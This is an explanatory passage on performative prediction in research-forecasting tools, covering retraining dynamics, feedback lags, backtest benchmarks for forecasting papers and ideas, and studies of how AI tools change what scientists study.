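PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when deploying the candidate changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*.

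In the project example, suppose the funder has deployed the stable model, 0.25, and is considering the optimal one, 0.33. On current data the optimal model has a risk of 0.194, against 0.1875 for the stable model, so any ordinary test would reject it. If the funder deployed it anyway, the data would change and the bracket would contribute −0.011, lowering the risk to 0.183. Collecting more data while the stable model is deployed wouldn't help, since even an infinite amount would give 0.194.

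How far a stable model can be from an optimal one depends on the strength of the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. The two nearly coincide when feedback is weak, but the bound allows a large gap when it is strong. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Steering also requires the influence over people's behaviour that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *performative power*, so a topic table that nobody reads can improve only by learning.

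### Searching for the optimal model

Retraining stops too early because it doesn't account for the effect of θ on the data. At the stable model in the project example, the gradient on current data is zero, but the slope of the performative risk is −0.1, so raising θ slightly would lower that risk. Operators could discover this by deploying slightly different models in turn and comparing the errors after each deployment.

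Following the slope downhill leads to the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can be dome-shaped even when the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges. Miller and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee convexity. The main one, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, applies when the operators deploy an average of two models. Any model's loss on the resulting data must be no higher than its loss on a corresponding mixture of the data from deploying each of the two. This holds, for example, when the loss is convex and a deployment shifts or stretches a fixed distribution by an amount linear in θ.

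When the shift is this simple, the operators can also deploy a few different models, estimate the shift from the results and then compute the best model without further deployments. If they publish 10% for a topic and it takes 15%, and later publish 30% and it takes 25%, the line through these points is R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, so they can publish 20% the next time. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, an approach like this converged much faster than repeated gradient descent. If the true response is curved, however, a straight line will give the wrong answer no matter how much data they collect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 analysis by Lin and Zrnic which found that a somewhat wrong model of the response can still beat a search without assumptions when data are scarce, and data are very scarce for most research forecasts.

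When the performative risk isn't convex, the operators have to explore more widely. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) adapted methods for *bandit problems*, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks an option and learns how good it was. A forecaster learns more than that from a deployment. Having seen the data D(φ), the operators can compute the risk of every other model on them, and the only thing they don't know is how far the data would shift. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gives the resulting limit:

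PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

The same argument gives a lower limit if the shift term is subtracted instead of added. In the project example, L = 1, because changing one outcome from failure to success changes the squared error by at most 1. Suppose the funder has deployed the stable model and is considering θ = 0.5, which gives every project a forecast of 0% or 100%. Its risk on current data is 0.25, and the possible shift is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so its performative risk is at least 0.20. That is worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so the funder can rule it out without deploying it. For the optimal model, the limits are about 0.178 and 0.211, so it could still have a lower risk than the stable model and is worth trying.

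The method still needs a great many deployments. Its total regret, the sum over T deployments of each model's performative risk minus the optimal model's, is at most about

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is a measure of the problem's complexity that is no larger than the number of parameters. Without feedback (ε = 0) only √T remains. With feedback and d = 10, halving the second term's contribution to the average regret takes 2¹², or about 4,000, times as many deployments. An online shop might manage that. A table that comes out every January can't.

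### When a field responds slowly

The 2020 framework assumes that the data depend only on which model is deployed, regardless of how long people take to react or what the operators deployed before. But research takes years to change. A doctoral student who picks a topic because of this January's table may publish nothing on it for two or three years, and by then the operators will have published several more tables.

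Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, handle such lags by replacing the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which this year's data depend on the deployed model and on last year's data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simple version in which a fraction λ of the population stays as it was in each round and the rest responds to the current model. For the topic table this gives

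yₜ = λyₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)R(pₜ),

where yₜ is the topic's actual share in year t and pₜ is the published forecast. Suppose λ = 0.8, so that a fifth of the field reconsiders its topic each year, and suppose that the operators retrain by publishing last year's share.

If readers follow the forecast, with R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, a topic that starts at 10% goes to 11%, 11.9% and 12.7% in successive years. It still approaches 20%, but takes almost seven years to cover half the distance, which took one year without the lag. If readers avoid crowds, with R(p) = 0.50 − 1.5p, the topic goes from 10% to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%. Without the lag, this response made retraining swing between 0 and 50%. The lag stops the swings because only a fifth of the field can overreact in any one year. If the whole field instead reacted at once but two years late, the swings would remain.

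A lag can also make a tool look less influential than it is. Suppose the topic's share is 10% and the operators publish a forecast of 30%. The share would eventually reach 25% in response, but after one year it is only 13%. If they had published 10%, the share after one year would have been 11%. Someone using only the first year's data would therefore estimate that twenty extra points in the forecast add two points to the share, when the full response to that one forecast would add ten.

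Brown, Hod and Kalemaj look for a stable pair, which is a model that retraining leaves unchanged and a distribution that further deployment of that model leaves unchanged. They show that retraining converges to such a pair under conditions like those of the 2020 theorem, if the data depend weakly enough on both the deployed model and the previous data. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models changes from 2Lε/γ to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) because a change in the model keeps affecting the data in later rounds. It shifts the data by ε in the first round and by a further ε² in the next, and the total, ε + ε² + ε³ + …, is ε/(1 − ε).

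These results show where retraining ends up, but they don't make it faster. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that finding a good model may take an impractical amount of time when a population adapts slowly and only real deployments produce data. They write that they know of no solution.

### Learning from a pilot group

The discussion so far has assumed that the operators see everyone's data. In practice, they might try the topic table at ten universities, retrain it on the results and then release it to the whole field. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on such a sample performs on the whole population when the sample, the population or both react to its forecasts.

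They prove upper bounds on the error. When only the sample reacts, the bound on how far the model falls short of the best one for the population has a part due to feedback, which is

L·Lₐ·B·(m/n)^(1/p) × (r^(T−1) − 1)/(r − 1), where r = ε(1 + Lₐ).

Here n is the size of the sample, m is the largest number of its members who change in any one round, and T is the number of training rounds. Lₐ limits how far the trained model moves when its data move, B is the largest possible distance between two data points, and p depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. This part stays bounded however often the operators retrain if r is below 1, but grows exponentially with the number of rounds if r is above 1. A larger sample helps only if the fraction that reacts, m/n, shrinks as the sample grows.

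Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The more people at the ten universities switch topics because of the table, the less their data reveal about everyone else. In the worst case, the wider population also reacts to the forecasts, but in the opposite way from the sample. Students in the pilot would move into the topics at the top of the table, as forecast, so the retrained model would look excellent, but students elsewhere would see the same table and avoid those topics.

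Rodemann and colleagues used German labour-market records to show how large the bounds are. Job centres give training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, which makes those people more likely to find work. Of 60,147 people in the sample who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature in their records fourteen days later. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's error on the population then exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3 in logistic loss, of which 0.29 comes from the reactions. For comparison, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a logistic loss of about 0.69. So a reaction rate of 3% weakens the guarantee considerably. The count of 1,816 includes anyone whose record changed, whatever the reason. Rodemann and colleagues call the calculation an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions,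 which are usually unavailable.

They recommend using the original model, trained before anyone reacted, for people outside the sample, and using the later samples to estimate how strongly the population will react. The original model has the tightest error bound, but not necessarily the smallest error. In the project example, where everyone reacts the same way, retraining reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.1875. Their advice suits operators who have no idea whether the field will react as the pilot group did.

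### Which assumptions a research field breaks

The theory assumes a fixed distribution map, which means that deploying the same model always produces the same reaction, even if the reaction is delayed. A research field probably violates this assumption more than any of the theory's others. Fields also change for outside reasons, and fewer people will trust a forecast table this year if it was badly wrong last year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work that models this loss of trust, but retraining on real papers mixes all of these changes together.

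The basic framework also has only one forecaster. A scientific field has many, including rival analytics firms, funders' own models and the chatbots that researchers ask for ideas, and each trains on data the others have influenced. Kehrenberg and colleagues review several extensions of the framework to multiple forecasters. Under the usual conditions of smoothness and convexity, simultaneous retraining can still converge, but Piliouras and Yu also describe conditions under which the forecasts become chaotic.

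Strong convexity is a problem for any tool built on a neural network, because the network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) partly get around this problem by assuming that people react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters, which is more realistic. They then need convexity only in the predictions, a condition that squared error satisfies. Li and Wai (2024) drop convexity altogether and get a weaker result. They show that training reaches a model that further small updates would barely change, but that model may not be the best one even on its own data.

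When a language model helps to write papers and its successor trains on those papers, the first model's output enters the data even if no one reacts to a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a convergence result by Bertrand and colleagues for generative models that train on their own output, but it requires the share of generated data to be small enough. That share is likely to grow as more researchers write with such models.

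The most important unknown is ε. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data respond to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an invented reaction to a real dataset. Perdomo and colleagues did this in 2020 with credit records, assuming that loan applicants would change their features at a certain cost to get a better score. Such experiments can confirm that the mathematics works for a given ε, but they can't show whether ε is 0.05 or 1.5 for scientists reading a topic table.

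Finally, the 2020 theorem assumes that the operators see the whole distribution after each deployment. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, in which retraining gets within a distance δ of the stable model if each round has roughly (1/(εδ))ᵐ cases, where m is the number of values that describe a case. With ten values, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case requirement is about 10¹⁴ cases a round. A simple model with one or two parameters would need far fewer, but the topic table gets only about two hundred cases a year.

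## Why accuracy on past papers does not show how a tool will do in use

Most published evidence about research-forecasting tools comes from backtests on past papers. Many tools score well, but developers define a correct forecast quite differently, and some definitions are easy to satisfy.

### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

Some tools treat a field as a network of concepts. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built such a network from 143,000 AI papers. They used keyword-extraction software to pick out about 64,000 concepts from the titles and abstracts, and linked two concepts once a paper mentioned both. Their forecasting task, which began as a public competition called Science4Cast, is an example of *link prediction*. A tool gets 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper has yet combined, and ranks them by how likely a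 paper is to combine them within one, three or five years.

The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for pairs that later appeared together in at least one paper, and more than 0.99 for those that did so in at least three.

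Simple methods can get close to these scores. One added up the number of links that each of the two concepts already had, so any two popular concepts ranked high. It involved no learning, but it beat some of the machine-learning methods. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that links this predictable may not surprise researchers, and that forecasting a link doesn't show whether the combination will matter.

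Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict importance as well, using citations as a stand-in. Their knowledge graph has about 38,000 concepts from optics and quantum physics and draws on 21 million papers. They trained a neural network to predict which pairs of concepts that were unlinked in 2016 would pass a given number of citations by 2019. It used 141 features of each pair, such as how similar the two concepts' existing links were and how often papers on each had been cited. When they tested it on pairs that were unlinked in 2019, using citations up to 2022, the AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds.

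Much of that accuracy seems to come from predicting which pairs will be linked at all. When Gu and Krenn used only pairs that did become linked, the network separated those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer with an AUC of only about 0.67 on the later data.

When successes are rare, the AUC is also a poor guide to how many forecasts will come true. In the test for pairs with at least ten citations, the AUC was 0.94, and one cutoff caught 83% of the successes while wrongly flagging 10% of the failures. But the average pair had 0.029 citations, so at most 0.29% of pairs could have had ten or more. Out of a million pairs, that cutoff would flag at most about 2,400 successes, along with nearly 100,000 failures.

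A user would look only at the top of the ranking, where the results are much better. The pairs that Gu and Krenn's network ranked highest averaged more than a thousand times as many citations as the average pair. Even so, when Gu and Krenn ranked every pair still unlinked in January 2023, the top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

Newer tools score slightly higher. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) report AUCs between 0.954 and 0.967 in four fields, including quantum computing and robotics. Their tool also predicts how often two concepts will appear together, which they say policymakers need to know when deciding how much to invest. If a funder used these forecasts to set its budget, the forecasts would help determine which links between concepts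 appeared.

### Predicting what particular researchers will think of

Networks of concepts leave out the people who do the research. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, add them. They define a discovery as the first published report that a known material has a certain property, or that a known drug is relevant to a certain disease. To predict discoveries, they simulate how researchers might come across a material:

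1. Start from a property, such as ferroelectricity, and pick a random paper that mentions it.
2. From that paper, pick a random material or author.
3. Pick another paper that involves the same material or author, and repeat.

If a material appears often on these random walks, people studying the property are likely to come across it through their own earlier work, their reading or their co-authors. The tool lists the 50 materials closest to the property, as measured by the walks.

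Sourati and Evans used only papers published before 2001 to predict discoveries of energy-related materials up to 2018. Their forecasts were correct about twice as often, on average, as those of the baselines, which included a model trained on the text of abstracts. For drugs, a model that took account of who wrote the papers was 43% more precise than an otherwise identical model that did not. The gain was largest for COVID-19. Of the treatments and vaccines that their two methods listed as of the start of 2020, 36% and 38% were in clinical trials by the end of the year, compared with 10% for a model that used only the content of papers.

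A drug counted as a correct forecast here if researchers started a trial of it, whether or not it helped patients. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that their models succeed by predicting human predictions. In a backtest, the list can't have caused the trials. But if someone had published it in January 2020, some laboratories might have chosen drugs from it to test, and each trial they started would have made the list look more accurate.

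The same information can also help a tool avoid what researchers would do anyway. Sourati and Evans look for pairs that seem scientifically related but that few people are in a position to think of, and call them "alien" hypotheses. They cite an older example from the information scientist Don Swanson. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder to blood viscosity, and another showed that fish oil reduces it, but no scientist was in a position to connect the two. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, and later experiments supported him. In an earlier preprint, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), Sourati and Evans reported that hypotheses chosen to avoid what researchers would pursue anyway showed no less scientific promise.

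This kind of tool is meant to list ideas that nobody will pursue soon, so the better it works, the fewer of its suggestions will appear in later papers. A backtest that counts those papers therefore can't show that the tool works. After release, however, its influence should be unusually easy to detect. Hardly anyone would have pursued these ideas unprompted, so if several papers on them appear within a couple of years, the list is a likely cause.

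### Predicting whole papers and ideas

Language models can forecast much more detailed ideas than a pair of concepts. PreScience, the benchmark by Ajith and colleagues that includes topic shares, has seven tasks. In the most ambitious one, a model writes a future paper's title and abstract from the earlier papers that influenced it most. A second language model then rates how similar they are to the real title and abstract, on a scale from 1 to 10.

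GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search all the earlier literature averaged 5.86. These scores look less impressive given that simply submitting one of the influential earlier papers unchanged scores 4.31. GPT-5 was also given the earlier papers that the future paper would build on, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

The best method for forecasting topic shares projected each topic's growth from the citation records of the researchers who published on it. Its R² was 0.17, meaning it accounted for 17% of the variation in how much the topics' shares changed. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line did almost as well, at 0.15. Another method, which used the citations of each topic's papers, produced forecasts that had the highest correlation with the actual changes, 0.61. But the sizes of the changes it forecast were so far off that its R² was −2.37, which is worse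 than forecasting the true average change for every topic. It might still be useful to a funder who only wanted to know which topics were rising. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on this task, so other methods may well do much better.

PreScience compares each generated abstract with a single real paper, which is harsh on a forecaster whose idea appeared in some other paper. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, published in September 2026, compares ideas with everything that a field publishes over roughly the next four months. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoff dates, which gives 624 test cases. Each case works as follows:

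1. The model reads some of the topic's papers from before the cutoff and proposes five ideas.
2. For each idea, a search program finds the ten most similar papers from after the cutoff.
3. Another language model compares the idea with each of those papers. It gives up to three points each for a shared problem, a shared method and agreement on specifics.
4. The idea counts as realized if some paper gets at least five of the six points for problem and method and at least two for specifics. Each paper can count for only one idea.

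When GPT-4.1 worked directly from up to 20 recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas was realized in 48.7% of cases. The rate rose to 75.6% when it first condensed up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph and then forecast from that paragraph alone. The share of individual ideas that were realized doubled from 15% to 30%. The summary may not account for the whole increase, since this version also drew on more papers and used an extra step.

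But vague ideas are easier to match. A proposal to make language models more reliable will resemble more papers than a proposal for a specific test of one failure. When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, summarized the literature first, at least one of its ideas matched a later paper in 95% of cases. To check whether its ideas were simply broader, the researchers had a language model rate ideas for breadth from 0 to 12 without seeing any later papers. Qwen's ideas averaged about 6.5 and GPT-4.1's about 3.6. Across the models in this comparison, 41% of the broadest ideas matched a later paper, compared with 21% of the narrowest.

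The benchmark's creators don't claim to know how much of Qwen's lead comes from its ideas being broad. Most of the lead survived a stricter matching rule, but a broad idea can pass that rule too. People also disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier study, eight annotators agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, scoring 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

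Broad forecasts also make it harder to detect a tool's influence once it is in use. If an idea is so broad that some paper would have matched it anyway, a match after release is no evidence that anyone read the forecast. If many researchers suddenly pursue a precise idea that the tool forecast, it is much more likely that the forecast influenced them.

Leakage may also have raised these scores, so the paper recommends freezing forecasts before the test papers appear. This would also rule out the forecasts' influence on those papers, but only if the forecasts stayed secret.

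### Training models to match later papers

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on this kind of test. They started with papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2024. For each paper, a language model wrote a plausible research proposal, as it might have looked before the work was done, and reasoning that could have led to that proposal. They then trained smaller models to produce such proposals from a research question and up to five earlier papers.

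Each new proposal's score was the highest similarity rating it received when compared with the ten most similar 2025 conference papers. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-14B from 63.0 to 69.7. But the research questions in this test came from real 2025 papers, with the key ideas removed, and someone trying to forecast the field wouldn't have next year's questions. The questions seem to account for much of the score. The untrained model scored 62.6 when given only the question, and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers.

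Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream or incremental work, because most conference papers are of that kind. An excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would get a low score.

If many researchers used a model trained like this, later papers would resemble its proposals more closely. Its score would then rise even if it had become no better at predicting what researchers would do without it.

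### Foresight and influence

*Automating Pursuitworthiness*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Khosrowi, explains what backtests can and can't show about such tools. In a backtest, a tool's forecasts can't have affected anyone's choices, so a tool that does well must have learned something about how researchers choose their projects or about the world itself, such as which materials are likely to have a useful property.

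Once a forecasting tool is released, researchers make some of their choices because of its forecasts. Its accuracy then depends on both how well it predicts research and how much its forecasts lead researchers to fulfil them. A tool that finds valuable research could therefore get the same score as one whose users follow it blindly. To tell them apart, we would need to know what researchers would have done without the tool.

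Khosrowi also doubts that accuracy on past papers shows that a tool's suggestions are worth following. A tool might correctly predict that someone will connect concepts A and B only because two well-funded institutions, one working on each, often collaborate. Tools are trained on published papers, so they learn little about promising ideas that journals rejected or funders turned down. He calls the step from "researchers are likely to do this" to "researchers should do this" a naturalistic fallacy. The same applies to alien hypotheses, because it isn't a reason to pursue an idea that nobody would otherwise pursue it.

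Khosrowi distinguishes five effects a tool might have on a field, supposing for the sake of argument that people can agree on which research is worth pursuing. The right-hand column of the table, which follows from his argument but isn't his, shows what the operators would find if they later checked which research directions researchers had taken up.

| Effect | What researchers do because of the tool | What the operators find |
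| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration | Pursue a direction sooner than they would have | A listed direction has papers |
| Expansion | Pursue a worthwhile direction they would have missed | A listed direction has papers |
| Misdirection | Pursue a direction that isn't worth the effort | A listed direction has papers |
| Foreclosure | Give up a worthwhile direction they would have pursued | An unlisted direction has no papers |
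| Prevention | Give up a direction that wasn't worth the effort | An unlisted direction has no papers |

All five effects make the tool look more accurate, and the operators can't tell expansion from misdirection, or foreclosure from prevention, by counting papers. Influence can also make a tool look less accurate. Khosrowi notes that some researchers may avoid the listed directions to escape competition, and then the tool's accuracy after release would understate its predictive ability.

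### How much of the accuracy did the list cause?

Suppose a tool lists 100 research directions that nobody has published on. In the first year the operators keep the list secret, and researchers take up 30 of the directions anyway. The next year the operators publish a new list of 100, and researchers take up 60. The operators could claim that their tool is now twice as accurate.

The tool may have improved, the field may have become busier, or people may have followed the list. To find out, the operators could have picked 200 directions that the tool rated as about equally likely, published a random half and kept the rest secret. If researchers then took up 60 of the published directions and 30 of the secret ones, publication would account for about 30 of the 60 successes. If they took up 50 of the secret ones, publication would account for only about 10. These estimates are rough because,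 with 100 directions in each group, chance alone could produce an estimate of 30 when the true number is anywhere from about 17 to 43.

A tool with almost no foresight could also get a total of 60. If researchers take up 5% of all unstudied directions in a typical year, a tool that picks directions at random would get about 5 right with its list kept secret. If the list were published and a large funder paid for work on everything on it, the same tool might get 60 right. The evidence that the first tool has some foresight is therefore not its total of 60 but its result before anyone saw its list, which was much better than chance.

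The comparison works only if the list doesn't affect how many unlisted directions researchers take up. Suppose the field has grown, so that without a list researchers would have taken up 40 directions in each group. The list draws people away from the unlisted directions, and researchers take up 60 listed and 30 unlisted. The difference is still 30, but publication has added only 20 successes to the list and removed 10 from the other group. Some of those 10 may have been worthwhile, and losing them would be foreclosure. The list could also draw interest to neighbouring unlisted directions, and then the difference would understate its effect on the listed ones.

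Even if the estimate of 30 is correct, it doesn't show which of Khosrowi's effects produced those 30. Waiting a few years would help to identify acceleration. If researchers later take up another 30 of the unlisted directions unprompted, the list probably just made similar work happen sooner. If the unlisted directions stay neglected, the list led researchers to do work they wouldn't otherwise have done for years, if ever, and someone has to judge whether that work was worth doing.

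### Objections

Khosrowi doesn't think influence is bad in itself. A tool that changed nothing would be useless, even for speeding up work that researchers would have done anyway. But if a developer defends the 30 extra successes by saying that a recommender is supposed to influence people, then accuracy is the wrong way to measure success. The developer should be able to say what the 30 extra projects achieved, and what the people who did them would have done instead.

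Developers often present a tool as a recommender but defend it by citing how accurately it forecasts. Krenn and colleagues, for example, describe predicting what scientists will work on as a first step towards suggesting topics that might have a high impact. Accurate prediction doesn't show that the suggestions will be good, though it may well be a useful step, since a tool that can predict what a field will do can also help people avoid duplicating that work.

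Another possible answer is that few researchers use these tools, so the forecasts can't have much effect yet. Khosrowi himself calls adoption largely speculative for now. If hardly anyone acts on the forecasts, a tool should be about as accurate after release as it would have been if kept secret, and the problem he raises is mostly about the future.

How widely a tool must be used before it changes outcomes depends on what it predicts. To raise a topic's share from 5% to 6% in a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, a forecast has to prompt about 100 extra papers. In link prediction, one paper is enough to make a forecast come true. Thirty readers who each wrote one paper on a different neglected direction could raise the number of successes from 30 to 60, even if no one else in the field had heard of the tool. The stricter test in Science4Cast, which requires three papers, would be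 harder to influence this way.

At least one system has already been tested for foresight and also influenced research. Khosrowi describes how a group at Imperial College London tested AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses. The researchers asked it about a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that they had already worked out in unpublished experiments, and its top hypothesis matched their result. The system couldn't have influenced experiments that were already finished, so in that respect the test was fair. The group also reported that some of the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses had opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If those lines lead to papers, anyone who later checks the hypotheses against the literature could mistake the system's influence for more foresight.

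The best answer to Khosrowi is that people can judge the value of a suggestion without waiting to see whether anyone takes it up. Wang and colleagues asked graduate students with reviewing experience to compare their best model's proposals with proposals based on published papers. Out of 60 pairs, the majority preferred the model's proposal in 25, preferred the other in 25, and rated 10 as ties. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals, with minor human help. One, a new way of prompting language models, raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%. The other, a method for combining trained models, also gave improvements.

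These results can't be due to the model's influence on the field, so they avoid the problem of separating foresight from influence. But they are weaker evidence that matching later papers is a good measure of quality. Wang and colleagues carried out only two proposals, both high-scoring, so nobody knows whether low-scoring proposals would have worked just as well.

Expert ratings may also reflect a field's habits. Khosrowi mentions SciMuse, another system by Gu and Krenn. They asked 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found 4,400 ideas suggested by the system, and nearly a quarter of the ideas received at least four points out of five. Gu and Krenn then trained models to predict the ratings. Khosrowi's worry about citations applies here too, because what established researchers find interesting depends partly on what their field already values.

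This problem is more serious in some kinds of research than in others. If a tool suggests that a material is ferroelectric, a laboratory can make the material and measure it, and the result doesn't depend on how many people were interested in it. Khosrowi concludes that there is currently no compelling reason to use these tools more or less, which seems too strong for cases like this. A laboratory that tested 50 of the tool's suggestions and 50 of its own ideas would learn something about whether the tool was worth using. For a new research question in machine learning or sociology, there may be no comparable measurement, and people will disagree for years about what the work was worth.

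Testing suggestions one at a time also can't detect foreclosure. All 30 extra projects in the example might be good, and the field could still be worse off if researchers gave up better projects to do them. The abandoned projects leave no results to judge. The best clue would be researchers taking up fewer unlisted directions after the list comes out, which the operators can see only if they recorded those directions in advance.

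## Measured effects of AI tools on what scientists study

Few research-forecasting tools have enough users for anyone to measure their effect on a whole field. Most of the evidence concerns other tools scientists use, from machine-learning methods to the order of papers in a daily email. This evidence gives some idea of how much a tool can change what scientists study, and how hard it is to establish such effects.

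### Scientists who use AI methods

The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers excluded computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI in science rather than its development.

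The papers that used AI were found with BERT, an early language model trained on titles and abstracts to tell papers in AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, and BERT scored 0.875 against their labels on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

"AI" here covers far more than language models. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than modern AI. Only 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later, when chatbots were widely available. The results for those years are in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. A biologist who asked a chatbot for a project and then did ordinary laboratory work wouldn't count as using AI,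 because the abstract wouldn't mention it. So the study is about AI as a research method and provides little evidence about AI as a source of topics.

Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Some of the gap in output probably arises because anyone with at least one AI paper counts as an adopter, and people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, an author of 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an adopter, and an author of ten papers only 7%. Adopters would then look much more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

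A matched comparison gives much smaller numbers. Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had started out similarly but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. Even these figures may be too high, because scientists who kept publishing had more chances to use AI later, and any who did so dropped out of the comparison group. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

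### What the 4.63% and the 22% measure

The study's best-known finding is that AI shrinks the range of topics by 4.63%. Hao and colleagues measured this as follows:

1. A second language model turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together.
2. A program draws 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same discipline.
3. For each sample it finds the average point, c, and then the distance from c to the farthest paper, max‖pᵢ − c‖. This distance is the sample's "knowledge extent".
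4. It repeats the draw 1,000 times and compares the medians.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Extent measures distance, so this doesn't mean that 4.63% of topics disappeared. A single unusual paper can determine a sample's extent, but AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which doesn't depend on one paper.

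A more serious problem is that the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, rather than a field before AI with the same field afterwards. A summary from the University of Chicago describes scientists who use AI as migrating to areas with abundant data, but the figure doesn't measure whether individual scientists changed topics. If AI helped some people write extra papers on popular problems while everyone else carried on as before, the AI papers would be narrower than the rest, but the field would still cover the same topics. Its coverage would shrink only if AI drew people away from outlying topics.

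Hao and colleagues found that AI was used more in topics whose titles and abstracts mentioned data more often. The correlation between how often a topic mentioned data and the share of its papers that used AI was 0.24 in the period up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. The correlations of AI use with a topic's earlier citations and with funders' priorities were all below 0.1. AI papers are likely to mention datasets, which may inflate the correlation with data. AI papers also covered a narrower range even among topics that mentioned data about equally often, so data can't be the whole explanation for the narrower range.

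The 22% fall is in what Hao and colleagues call follow-on engagement. If n papers cite the same earlier work, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and engagement is the fraction of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%, and a 22% fall would leave about seven linked pairs. The measure counts citations between papers, so it is only a rough guide to how much scientists interact.

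Hao and colleagues describe the papers that cluster around popular AI work as "lonely crowds", whose authors do overlapping work without noticing each other. That may be right, but papers citing an AI study also covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers citing other work. Some of them may share only a method. For example, a heart specialist and a geologist who use the same image classifier have little reason to cite each other.

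### Tools that widen research

At least one AI tool seems to have moved scientists towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold2 predicts the structure of a protein, which laboratories otherwise have to work out by slow and expensive experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2 arrived, basic research on proteins without a previously known structure increased relative to research on proteins with one. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of AI papers with other papers, because it measures how research on particular proteins changed when the tool appeared. It also fits with the idea that AI steers research towards subjects with available data, since AlphaFold2 supplied structural data for proteins that had lacked it.

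The effect may depend on how capable the tool is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also discusses economic models by Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes well-understood problems easier to work on, so scientists work on them more. They turn to more novel research only when AI is capable enough. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the opposite order in medicine, where AI first expanded the range of knowledge and later shrank it. The paper draws on 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025.

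In the same work, scientists judged research ideas written by AI. Among ideas of similar rated quality, the strongest predictor of whether scientists would adopt one was how closely it resembled their own ideas. If people generally treat suggestions this way, a tool that offers a wide range of topics might still leave most of its users close to their original topics. Senior and highly cited scientists were less inclined to adopt the ideas, so a tool's influence could depend on who uses it.

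### A simulated year of AI research

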